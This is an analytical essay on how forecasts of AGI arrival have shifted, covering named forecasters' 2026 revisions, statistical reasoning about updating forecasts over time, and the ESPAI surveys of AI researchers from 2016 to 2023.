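METR's report led several well-known forecasters to publish new estimates within about two weeks. They were not all estimating the same thing.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
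| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger | Superhuman AI researcher | Less than 50% in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Christiano gave probabilities rather than a median year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of AI capable of overthrowing a government at one in three, assuming nobody slows AI development. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for an actual takeover, which is lower because such a system might never try, or might fail. Neither figure gives a date for AGI or shows how much his forecast had changed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but gave the interview as a private citizen.

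Patel's forecast carries some weight because he had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job made it less useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that this weakness matters, but expected superintelligence by 2030. A skeptic's change of mind is more informative than another early date from someone who has always given one. It is also more likely to attract attention, so it has the same selection problem as the ten people in the first example.

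Mowshowitz supported the move toward shorter timelines but worried that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that many of these forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. If he is right, the cluster of revisions in November reflects when a persuasive report appeared, and much of the progress behind it had already happened.

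Erdil kept a much later date. He gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that the two agreed on more than he had expected. Erdil may have shortened his timeline too. He had earlier appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode called "AGI is still 30 years away", though a title is a poor record of a forecast and may refer to a different milestone.

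Longtime critics have not joined the November revisions, but some had changed their estimates earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls claims of imminent AGI marketing, according to Voss. Yet 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to think AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, and that by 2025 both thought it was probably about ten years away. This change is good evidence that timelines really shortened, since both men were prominent for doubting AGI. An old quotation from a skeptic can therefore mislead, and Voss supported the case for longer timelines with a 2024 comment by François Chollet, another skeptic.

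Timelines in this circle have also changed direction quickly. According to the same article, people working on AI shortened their timelines in early 2025, lengthened them later that year and shortened them again by February 2026. Its author thought that both the calm of late 2025 and the new urgency had probably gone too far. An article comparing early 2025 with the end of that year would have reported the opposite trend from one comparing the end of 2025 with November 2026.

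### Todd's scoring of forecasters

A list of named people might still deserve attention if those people have been more accurate than others. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

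Todd also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, and it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

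The errors went in both directions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by then.

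The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, although most people expected progress to be slower than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

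These results are a good reason to take short timelines more seriously than many people did in 2025, but they are weaker evidence about who has the right date for AGI. Todd's comparisons mostly concern test scores and revenue over a short period, and when progress is unexpectedly fast, people who expect everything to happen soon will score well whatever their reasons. Company leaders' errors could also matter more over longer periods. If their AGI forecasts are off in the same proportion as their six-month predictions, "two years away" means anything from two to six years.

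### Following the same people

Individual forecasts have two advantages over most surveys. A reader can follow one person over time, and the person often explains what changed. A survey average can't show whether respondents moved because of a new result, a corrected mistake or someone else's opinion. In 2025 Greenblatt became less confident that AI would soon automate AI research. He had thought unusually fast progress that year was plausible, and it had not happened, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains an update in the other direction. Its author had expected AI to handle programming tasks about four times longer than those in METR's tests when the results were easy to check, and now put the figure at around 20 times.

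Kokotajlo's forecasts are well documented, but some of the apparent fall in his AGI median during 2020, from 2050 to 2030, may come from a change of milestone. The Project inferred the 2050 figure from a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the 2030 figure was his date for a "point of no return", which humanity could pass before AGI arrives.

Researchers can avoid selecting people for their answers by fixing the list in advance and reporting everyone on it. They could take everyone who published a median year for a particular milestone during 2023, look up or request their current forecasts, and report how many people moved earlier, moved later or stayed the same. They would keep people who have since lost interest in the subject and not add anyone who became famous after 2023. People who have published nothing new also count. If ten of 20 people have new dates that average four years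 earlier than their old ones, and the other ten haven't changed their minds, the average for the full list has moved by only two years.

The trend in AGI forecasts can look very different depending on who is quoted. In 2021, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029 and Lifland's was about 2060. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved more than a year later, to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved about 25 years earlier, to January 2035. Accurate profiles of the two men would have given readers opposite ideas of where forecasts were heading.

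## What the passage of time does to a forecast

Someone who predicted AGI by 2060 in 2016, and again in 2022, gave the same date both times, but the wait fell from 44 years to 38. If D is the forecast date and s is the year of the forecast, the years remaining are

R = D − s.

Between two surveys, the change in the number of years remaining (R) equals the change in the forecast date (D) minus the years that have passed. A writer can therefore make timelines look stable by reporting D, or shorter by reporting R.

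Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described ESPAI's timeline for HLMI as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 37, but the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. Grace gave both sets of figures, which show that six of the eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. The wait can also shorten while the date moves later. Between the same two surveys, the wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from nine years to seven, while the date moved from 2025 to 2029.

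The choice between D and R depends on what a consistent forecaster would predict if years passed without AGI and she learned nothing else.

### When nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster has the cumulative distribution F, and year t ends without AGI. She has to drop the probability she had placed on the years up to t and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 100% again. Her new probability of AGI by year y is

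P(T ≤ y | T > t) = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for F(y) gives her new median year, which is the year y at which

F(y) = 0.5 + F(t)/2.

If she had placed 10% of her probability on the years that have now passed, her new median is the year by which she originally gave AGI a 55% chance of arriving.

Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast shows how large the effect can be. It gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033. If January 2029 comes without expert-level AI and he learns nothing else, his median will move from 2030 to 2033, the year his original forecast reaches 64%. A reporter could then write that he had pushed AGI back by three years, even though he had only applied his original forecast.

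The simplest case is a constant hazard, which means that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it. A forecaster who in 2016 had a median of 2061, 45 years away, would put that chance at about 1.5% a year. Her probability of AGI within n years would be

F = 1 − 2^(−n/45).

Over ten years this comes to 14%, so in 2026 her median is 2071, the year by which she originally gave AGI a 57% chance of arriving. Her median will stay 45 years away as long as AGI has not arrived and she hears no other news. If she still says 2061 in 2026, she has shortened her timeline by ten years relative to this baseline, and now gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year instead of 1.5%.

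Other beliefs lead to other baselines. Someone might expect AGI when computers reach a certain level of power, and so put most of her probability on the years around 2061. A decade without AGI would hardly surprise her. Another person might think the yearly chance is constant but not know how large it is. Each year without AGI should then lower his estimate of that chance.

To work out how to update in that situation, Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the best-known rule for such problems, this person would start with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, which Davidson considered far too high. He preferred starting values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the starting chance is 1 in 300, then at his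 favored rate of learning, 64 years without AGI reduce the chance for the following year to 1 in 364. The median wait grows from about 300 years to about 364, or one year for every year that passes, so the median date moves roughly two years later each year.

The table compares forecasters who each hold one of these three beliefs and who all gave a median of 2061 in 2016. The first row uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the last uses Davidson's rule with a starting median of 45 years.

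| Belief in 2016 | Probability of AGI by 2026 | Median in 2026 after no AGI and no other news |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will come around 2061 | 1% | 2061 |
| The yearly chance is constant and known | 14% | 2071 |
| The yearly chance is constant but unknown | 18% | 2081 |

A forecaster whose median is still 2061 in 2026 may have changed nothing, or may have shortened her timeline by ten or twenty years. To tell which, a reader also needs to know how much probability she had placed on the years that have passed.

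Davidson also concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036. When he measured progress by growth in computing power instead of calendar years, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected developers to add computing power quickly. A very low probability would have to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI is extremely hard to build.

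The updating formula also helps explain why ESPAI's 10% year moved later between 2016 and 2023 while its 50% year moved earlier. After a period without AGI, the new 10% year is the year in which the old forecast reached a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × F(t). If the 2016 respondents gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving before the 2023 survey, their new 10% year should have been their old 17% year. A straight line between their published 10% and 50% years puts that in about 2031. The 2023 respondents said 2027, so even the early part of the forecast seems to have shortened relative to what the passage of time alone would produce.

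### Predictable and unpredictable changes

A coherent forecaster cannot expect her probability for a fixed date to rise on average. If she did, she would already have a reason to raise it. In symbols,

E[p_later] = p_now.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In 2016, the forecaster with a constant hazard gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 and about a one-in-seven chance of arriving by 2026. Her probability for 2061 would rise to 100% if AGI arrived by 2026 and fall to 42% if it didn't. The weighted average is (1/7) × 100% + (6/7) × 42%, or 50%.

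She could therefore predict in 2016 that she would probably lower her estimate. The small chance of a large rise, if AGI arrived, balanced the likely small falls. But anyone who studies her forecasts before AGI arrives sees only the falls. For the same reason, if AGI has not arrived, coherent forecasters should on average have lowered their probability that it will arrive by a fixed date.

The probability for a later period, by contrast, rises as years pass without AGI. Pruss (2023) gives the example of a cable technician who is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. As the morning passes without him, the customer becomes more confident that he will come in the afternoon. In the constant-hazard example, ten years without AGI raise the chance that it arrives between 2051 and 2061 from 8.3% to 9.7%, although the forecaster is no more optimistic than before.

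The average of a forecaster's possible future medians can differ from her current median. By 2026, the constant-hazard forecaster's median will be 2071 if AGI has not arrived, and otherwise it will be the year AGI arrived. The probability-weighted average of these possibilities is about 2064, three years later than her original median.

A forecaster can also expect her median to move earlier. Suppose she gives a 40% chance to AGI in the 2030s and a 60% chance to AGI in the 2070s, with each year of a decade equally likely. Her median is about 2072. If she expects to find out soon which decade is right, her median has a 60% chance of becoming 2075 and a 40% chance of becoming 2035. The average of these is 2059, so she should expect her median to fall by 13 years even though her beliefs are consistent. The mean date does not drift in this way, but few surveys report it, and it is infinite for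 anyone who gives some probability to "never".

The no-drift property limits how likely a large rise in a probability can be. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that one of their probabilities will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who in 2020 gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance could coherently have thought it up to 50% likely that her estimate would one day reach 20%. Smaller rises can be much more likely. If an impressive new system would raise her estimate from 40% to 45% and a disappointing one would cut it to 20%, she can be 80% sure that she will raise it.

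### A run of revisions in one direction

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's medians as 2070 in 2018, 2050 and then 2030 in 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 in late 2022. His views changed less than these dates suggest, even apart from the change of milestone in 2020. The Project inferred the first two medians from his probability for 2040, which rose only from 30% to 40%, so a rise of ten percentage points became a shift of twenty years. This weakens any argument that he should have seen the pattern and moved to 2027 much sooner.

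A run like this can also occur when someone updates perfectly. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance. Each year brings either encouraging or discouraging news, and the chance of encouraging news is 70% if AGI is coming by 2040 and 30% if it isn't. Three encouraging years in a row take her from 30% to 50%, 70% and then 84%. These are the numbers Bayes' rule gives, even though she looks as if she keeps reacting too slowly. On average, about 12 in 100 forecasters following separate questions of this kind would have the same run.

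Consistent errors across many forecasts are harder to excuse, but even these may be rational. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, studied professional forecasts of interest rates and official American forecasts of economic growth. They showed that Bayesian forecasters who have to learn how the economy works can make biased forecasts, and that an outsider could predict these forecasters' errors from their revisions. AI forecasters know even less about the process they are forecasting. Slow updaters produce more runs of revisions, so a single run is evidence, though weak, that a person updates too slowly.

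### Testing for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the no-drift property into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. For a coherent forecaster, over any period,

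expected movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p).

In their example, a person about to watch two tosses of a fair coin gives two heads a 25% chance. Her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time, the first toss is tails and her probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. The other half, the first toss is heads and her probability rises to 50%, then the second toss takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, the same as the uncertainty the tosses removed.

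Now suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 20% to 40%, back to 20%, up to 40% and down to 30%. The movement is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.13. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.21, a reduction of −0.05, so her movement exceeds the reduction by 0.18. She has changed her mind repeatedly without becoming more certain, which suggests that she may be overreacting to the news.

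One question is rarely enough to prove this. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin show that a coherent forecaster's movement exceeds 2.69 no more than 5% of the time, and they believe the true cutoff is about 1.31. A swing between 40% and 60% adds only 0.04, so a forecast would need more than 30 such swings to reach even 1.31. The test works better on many questions. Augenblick and Rabin examined nearly 300 geopolitical questions answered by over 3,000 forecasters between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than expected from coherent forecasters. These forecasters changed their minds too much, which is a reason not to assume that AI forecasters change theirs too little.

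The test has serious limits for AGI because the question has not resolved. Suppose a forecaster steadily comes to expect AGI sooner, raising her probability from 20% to 80% in six equal steps. Over the first three steps, which take her to 50%, the movement is 0.03 and her uncertainty rises by 0.09, so she appears to have moved too much. Over the last three, the movement is again 0.03 but her uncertainty falls by 0.09, so she appears to have moved too little.

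The fact that AGI has not yet arrived also biases the result. A forecaster who assumes the same constant hazard as before would give AGI by 2040 a 31% chance in 2016 and, after ten years without AGI, a 19% chance in 2026. If she makes that change in a single revision, the movement is 0.013, while her uncertainty falls by 0.057. She would seem to have become more certain than the evidence justified, but only because the data leave out the possible histories in which AGI arrived and her probability rose to 100%.

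Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because they are all reacting to much the same news about the same event. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on their main test, which would take a hundred separate questions at 0.03 per question. The test also doesn't work on a list of median years. Even for mean dates, a coherent forecaster could produce any sequence, so judging the sequence requires knowing how uncertain she was.

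### "AGI is always 20 years away"

People often joke that AGI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which indicated when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the year given a 50% chance if there was one. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgment call. The data include his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he disowned in *AI timeline prediction data*.

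Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 predictions attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts "weak evidence" for the joke that AI is always about 20 years away, but concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. Almost two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside that range, so "always" is a large exaggeration.

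The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

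Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by field. Overall, 36% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The original analysis had found the same overall share in a narrower range, so the clustering now looked weaker. It came mostly from AGI researchers and futurists, although some of the four groups were very small.

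The database also contained duplicates, survey results recorded as if they were one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. AI Impacts removed these for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and added a few entries, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years to AI was 0.13, which is consistent with people in every period predicting about the same wait. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence of what people have "always" thought.

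The forecasts also came from a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or the people Kruel interviewed. People who volunteer a prediction may also have more exciting views than those who wait to be asked. AI Impacts estimated that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

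Muehlhauser also found that some of the most famous early predictions are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The median respondent in the 1972 poll that Michie reported was much more cautious, choosing 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law were true, young people would also predict a much longer wait than old people, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

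A forecaster who says "20 years" every time could be consistent. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait is 20 years, the median wait stays at 20 years until AGI arrives. But the forecaster must also believe that there was only a one-in-eight chance of going 60 years without AGI. After a few decades without it, most people would suspect that the yearly chance was lower than they had thought, and their predicted wait would grow.

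In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his predicted date moved 16 years later, and the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

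## The surveys of AI researchers repeated since 2016

The predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database answered many different questions, so they are of little use for judging whether expert opinion has changed. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest series that asks the same kind of people nearly identical questions about AGI. Its organizers have published timeline results from three rounds. The forecast date for machines that can do every task, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

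### The three published rounds

In every round, the organizers emailed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | May 3 to June 28 | June 12 to August 3 | October 11 to 24 |
| People invited | 2015 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2022 authors at six venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
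| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 figures in the last two rows are totals before data cleaning. NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML are major machine learning conferences. In 2022 the organizers invited only half the authors because they were sharing the address list with another survey. In 2023 they added the machine learning conference ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

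The organizers kept adjusting how they recruited respondents. According to AI Impacts, survey lead Katja Grace tried emails with different logos and affiliations in 2022 and found no systematic difference between them. The response rate was 8–9% at first and about 17% after several reminders. In 2023 the organizers offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. A substantially larger share of the first group responded, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone.

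One link in the 2023 invitation led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which gives a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks "in 45 years". Nobody knows how many people read it before answering. Those who did may have given answers closer to that figure, which would make the 2023 drop look smaller than it was.

The wording of the HLMI and FAOL questions stayed the same, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the survey. These changes could have affected the FAOL answers, since the questions that precede FAOL may be one reason for its late date. A larger share of respondents also finished the survey in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%). This probably had little effect on the HLMI comparison, because about 62% of all respondents gave a usable HLMI answer in each year.

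The largest change was the move from two venues to six. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 50% years for the original and new venues differed by about three months for HLMI, six years for FAOL, and less than seven months for nearly all the narrower tasks. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the 13-year drop in HLMI and at most a small part of the 48-year drop in FAOL.

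This check compares people who answered in the same year, so it can't show whether NeurIPS and ICML authors were a different group by 2023. The two conferences had grown a lot. The organizers contacted 1,634 of their authors in 2016. In 2022, they received 738 responses at a response rate of 17%, which implies about 4,300 invitations. Those invitations went to half of the conferences' authors, so there were about 8,600 in total, roughly five times the 2016 number. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so at least half had probably entered it after the 2016 survey.

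Newer researchers did not give significantly different HLMI dates in 2023, but region is more of a concern. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Moving ten percent of the sample from one group to the other could therefore change the combined date by roughly four years. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so a change in the mix of respondents could have hidden a modest change of opinion in either direction.

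### The drop between 2022 and 2023

The 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For FAOL, it was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives two 2016 figures for FAOL, 2136 and 2138, one in its text and the other in a table. The original estimate of 122 years from 2016 matches 2138.

The organizers tested whether the latest drop could be due to chance differences in which researchers were sampled. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the highest and lowest answers in each group, so a few answers of "never" can't determine the result. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the drop was statistically significant for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052).

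The same test gives an estimate of how much each wait shortened. A negative number means that the wait grew longer.

| Milestone | Years by which the average wait shortened | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| The last occupation to be automated | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
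| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |

These numbers appear to measure the time remaining until a milestone rather than its date, so a little over a year of each comes from the time between the surveys. Subtracting that time would still leave a shift of about six years at the low end of the HLMI interval. However, the test only addresses random sampling error, and it would give the same result if the people who expected HLMI soon had become more willing to answer.

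The shift was smaller than the 17-year gap between the two question formats in 2023, but its direction does not depend on the format. Even the 2023 fixed-years answers, which gave the later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, about three years less than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

The changes of 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL are almost identical as proportions. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about 35%, even though different respondents answered the two questions and disagreed by decades about the date.

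The change looks less dramatic when measured as a probability. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between these points gives about 33% by 2047, though the real curve was probably a little higher. The 2023 respondents gave 50% by 2047, so the 13-year drop corresponds to a rise of about 17 percentage points or somewhat less.

### Thirty-two narrower tasks

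Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a bestselling novel. The 50% year moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. If each task had been equally likely to move in either direction, at least 21 would have moved earlier about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a general shift, especially because the tasks are related. The paper reports a standard error of 0.18 years for the average, but a standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies about 0.35.

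The change is more consistent when measured in waits instead of dates. In the fixed-probabilities group, the average wait shortened for 27 of the 32 tasks. The change was statistically significant for seven tasks, all with shorter waits, while chance alone would produce one or two significant results. The wait for writing a bestseller fell the most, by about six years. These results suggest that many of the dates that moved later did so by less than the time between the surveys.

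The simplest explanation for why researchers moved HLMI 13 years earlier but the tasks only one is that they already expected most of the tasks soon. Suppose a researcher in 2022 expected a task in six and a half years, and by 2023 had cut all her expected waits by 35%. She would now expect the task in 4.2 years. Her wait would be 2.3 years shorter, but 1.2 years had passed, so the date would move only about one year earlier. The same reduction would move an HLMI date more than a decade earlier, so both shifts could come from the same change of opinion.

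This doesn't fit every task. The survey's 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, so the expected wait could have shortened by many years. In the fixed-probabilities group it didn't change, although the confidence interval runs from seven years longer to seven years shorter. The expected wait for AI that can replace truck drivers didn't change either.

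Another possibility is that researchers changed their minds mainly about the hardest work. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task to be automated. Automating AI research decades sooner than expected could bring HLMI much closer without changing when machines can do laundry or transcribe speech. The large reductions in the forecast times for automating AI researchers' work and the last remaining occupation support this explanation.

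But respondents don't seem to have worked out their HLMI dates from the tasks HLMI includes. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. That is three years later than their equivalent forecast for HLMI, which includes solving such problems. Different people answered the two questions, but both groups were random samples of the same researchers. This suggests that many people answered the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast AI was advancing. One remarkable product could change that impression a great deal, while forecasts for specific tasks changed much less.

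The task results therefore support the direction of the HLMI change better than its size. They make it harder to argue that nothing changed between 2022 and 2023, but they can't show whether a 13-year drop was a reasonable response to the evidence or an overreaction.

### What changed since 2016

An appendix to the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares all three rounds. It shows that the 2023 survey had earlier 50% years but later 10% years than the 2016 survey for both FAOL and HLMI. Across the three rounds, the 10% year for FAOL went from 2036 to 2050 and then to 2037.

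The one-year difference for FAOL between 2016 and 2023 is too small to mean much, especially with only 97 answers in 2016. More strikingly, the 10% year for FAOL moved 14 years later between 2016 and 2022, then almost all the way back by 2023. The 50% year also moved later by 2022, by more than two decades, so the survey provides no evidence that timelines were generally shortening before then.

Forecasts for narrower milestones mostly moved later too. The journal version compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and finds that 15 had later dates by 2023. Forecasts for three of the four occupations also moved later, while the forecast for AI researcher moved earlier.

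The passage of time explains some of this. In 2016, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. Seven years later, those dates could move only a few years earlier, but they could easily move later. The organizers also kept every task in the survey, including any that AI might already have been able to do. A respondent who thinks such a task is still a year or two away will give a later date in every new round.

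Over the whole period, therefore, researchers came to expect the most distant milestones sooner and many of the nearer ones later. Someone could cite the tasks to argue that experts had become more cautious since 2016, or cite HLMI to argue the opposite.

### One jump in fourteen months

The 2023 survey followed what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released their own chatbots. Two widely signed letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments began discussing how to regulate it.

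Researchers could have learned a lot from the new systems, because a single program that wrote essays, explained jokes and produced working code was evidence that AI was becoming more general. Generality matters more for HLMI than for any one task. But respondents also spent those months surrounded by news about AI, and the survey can't measure the influence of the public mood separately from what they learned from the technology itself.

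Answers to the remaining questions give some evidence of whether a different kind of person responded in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. It should have risen if people worried about advanced AI had been much more eager to take part. The median answers about whether AI would set off an explosion of technological progress after HLMI were the same in both years. These results make a large influx of worried researchers unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about an influx of researchers who were excited by ChatGPT and had no strong opinions about its dangers.

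Even if the whole drop was a real change of opinion, two surveys can't establish a trend. The predicted wait for HLMI fell by 13 years in the roughly 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. At that rate, it would have reached zero around the end of 2025. Between 2016 and 2023, it fell from 45 years to 24, and at that slower rate it would reach zero around 2032. Neither calculation is a sensible forecast. They differ by more than six years because nearly two-thirds of the total reduction happened in the final 14 months.

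The three results are consistent with different histories. Estimates may have been stable until late 2022 and then dropped abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. They may have begun to shift as soon as the 2022 survey closed and still been shifting when the 2023 survey began. They may also have dropped further in the spring of 2023 and partly recovered by October. Under each history, we would expect researchers to have given different answers a year later.

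### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in 2024, which could show whether the drop continued, stopped or reversed. When AlexChalk (2025) asked about newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. The AI Impacts FAQ on the survey's methods later described them as "coming soon". The journal article of October 2025 covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds, with comparisons to 2016. AI Impacts does not appear to have released any timeline results from the 2024 round by early December 2026, so the published series stops in October 2023.

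In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result can't serve as a fourth point in ESPAI's series because it is an opinion about policy and gives no date for AGI. A researcher might want to slow AI because she expects AGI within two years, or because she dislikes what companies are doing with their current systems.

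The gap matters because the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers believe now. Respondents' forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem was 2050. Todd dates AI's apparent solution of a Millennium Prize Problem to September 2026, about 24 years earlier, though ESPAI's question also required the AI to work without further human input. Many respondents would presumably give earlier dates for mathematics if asked again. It is much less certain that they would also give earlier dates for HLMI, which includes surgery and electrical wiring.

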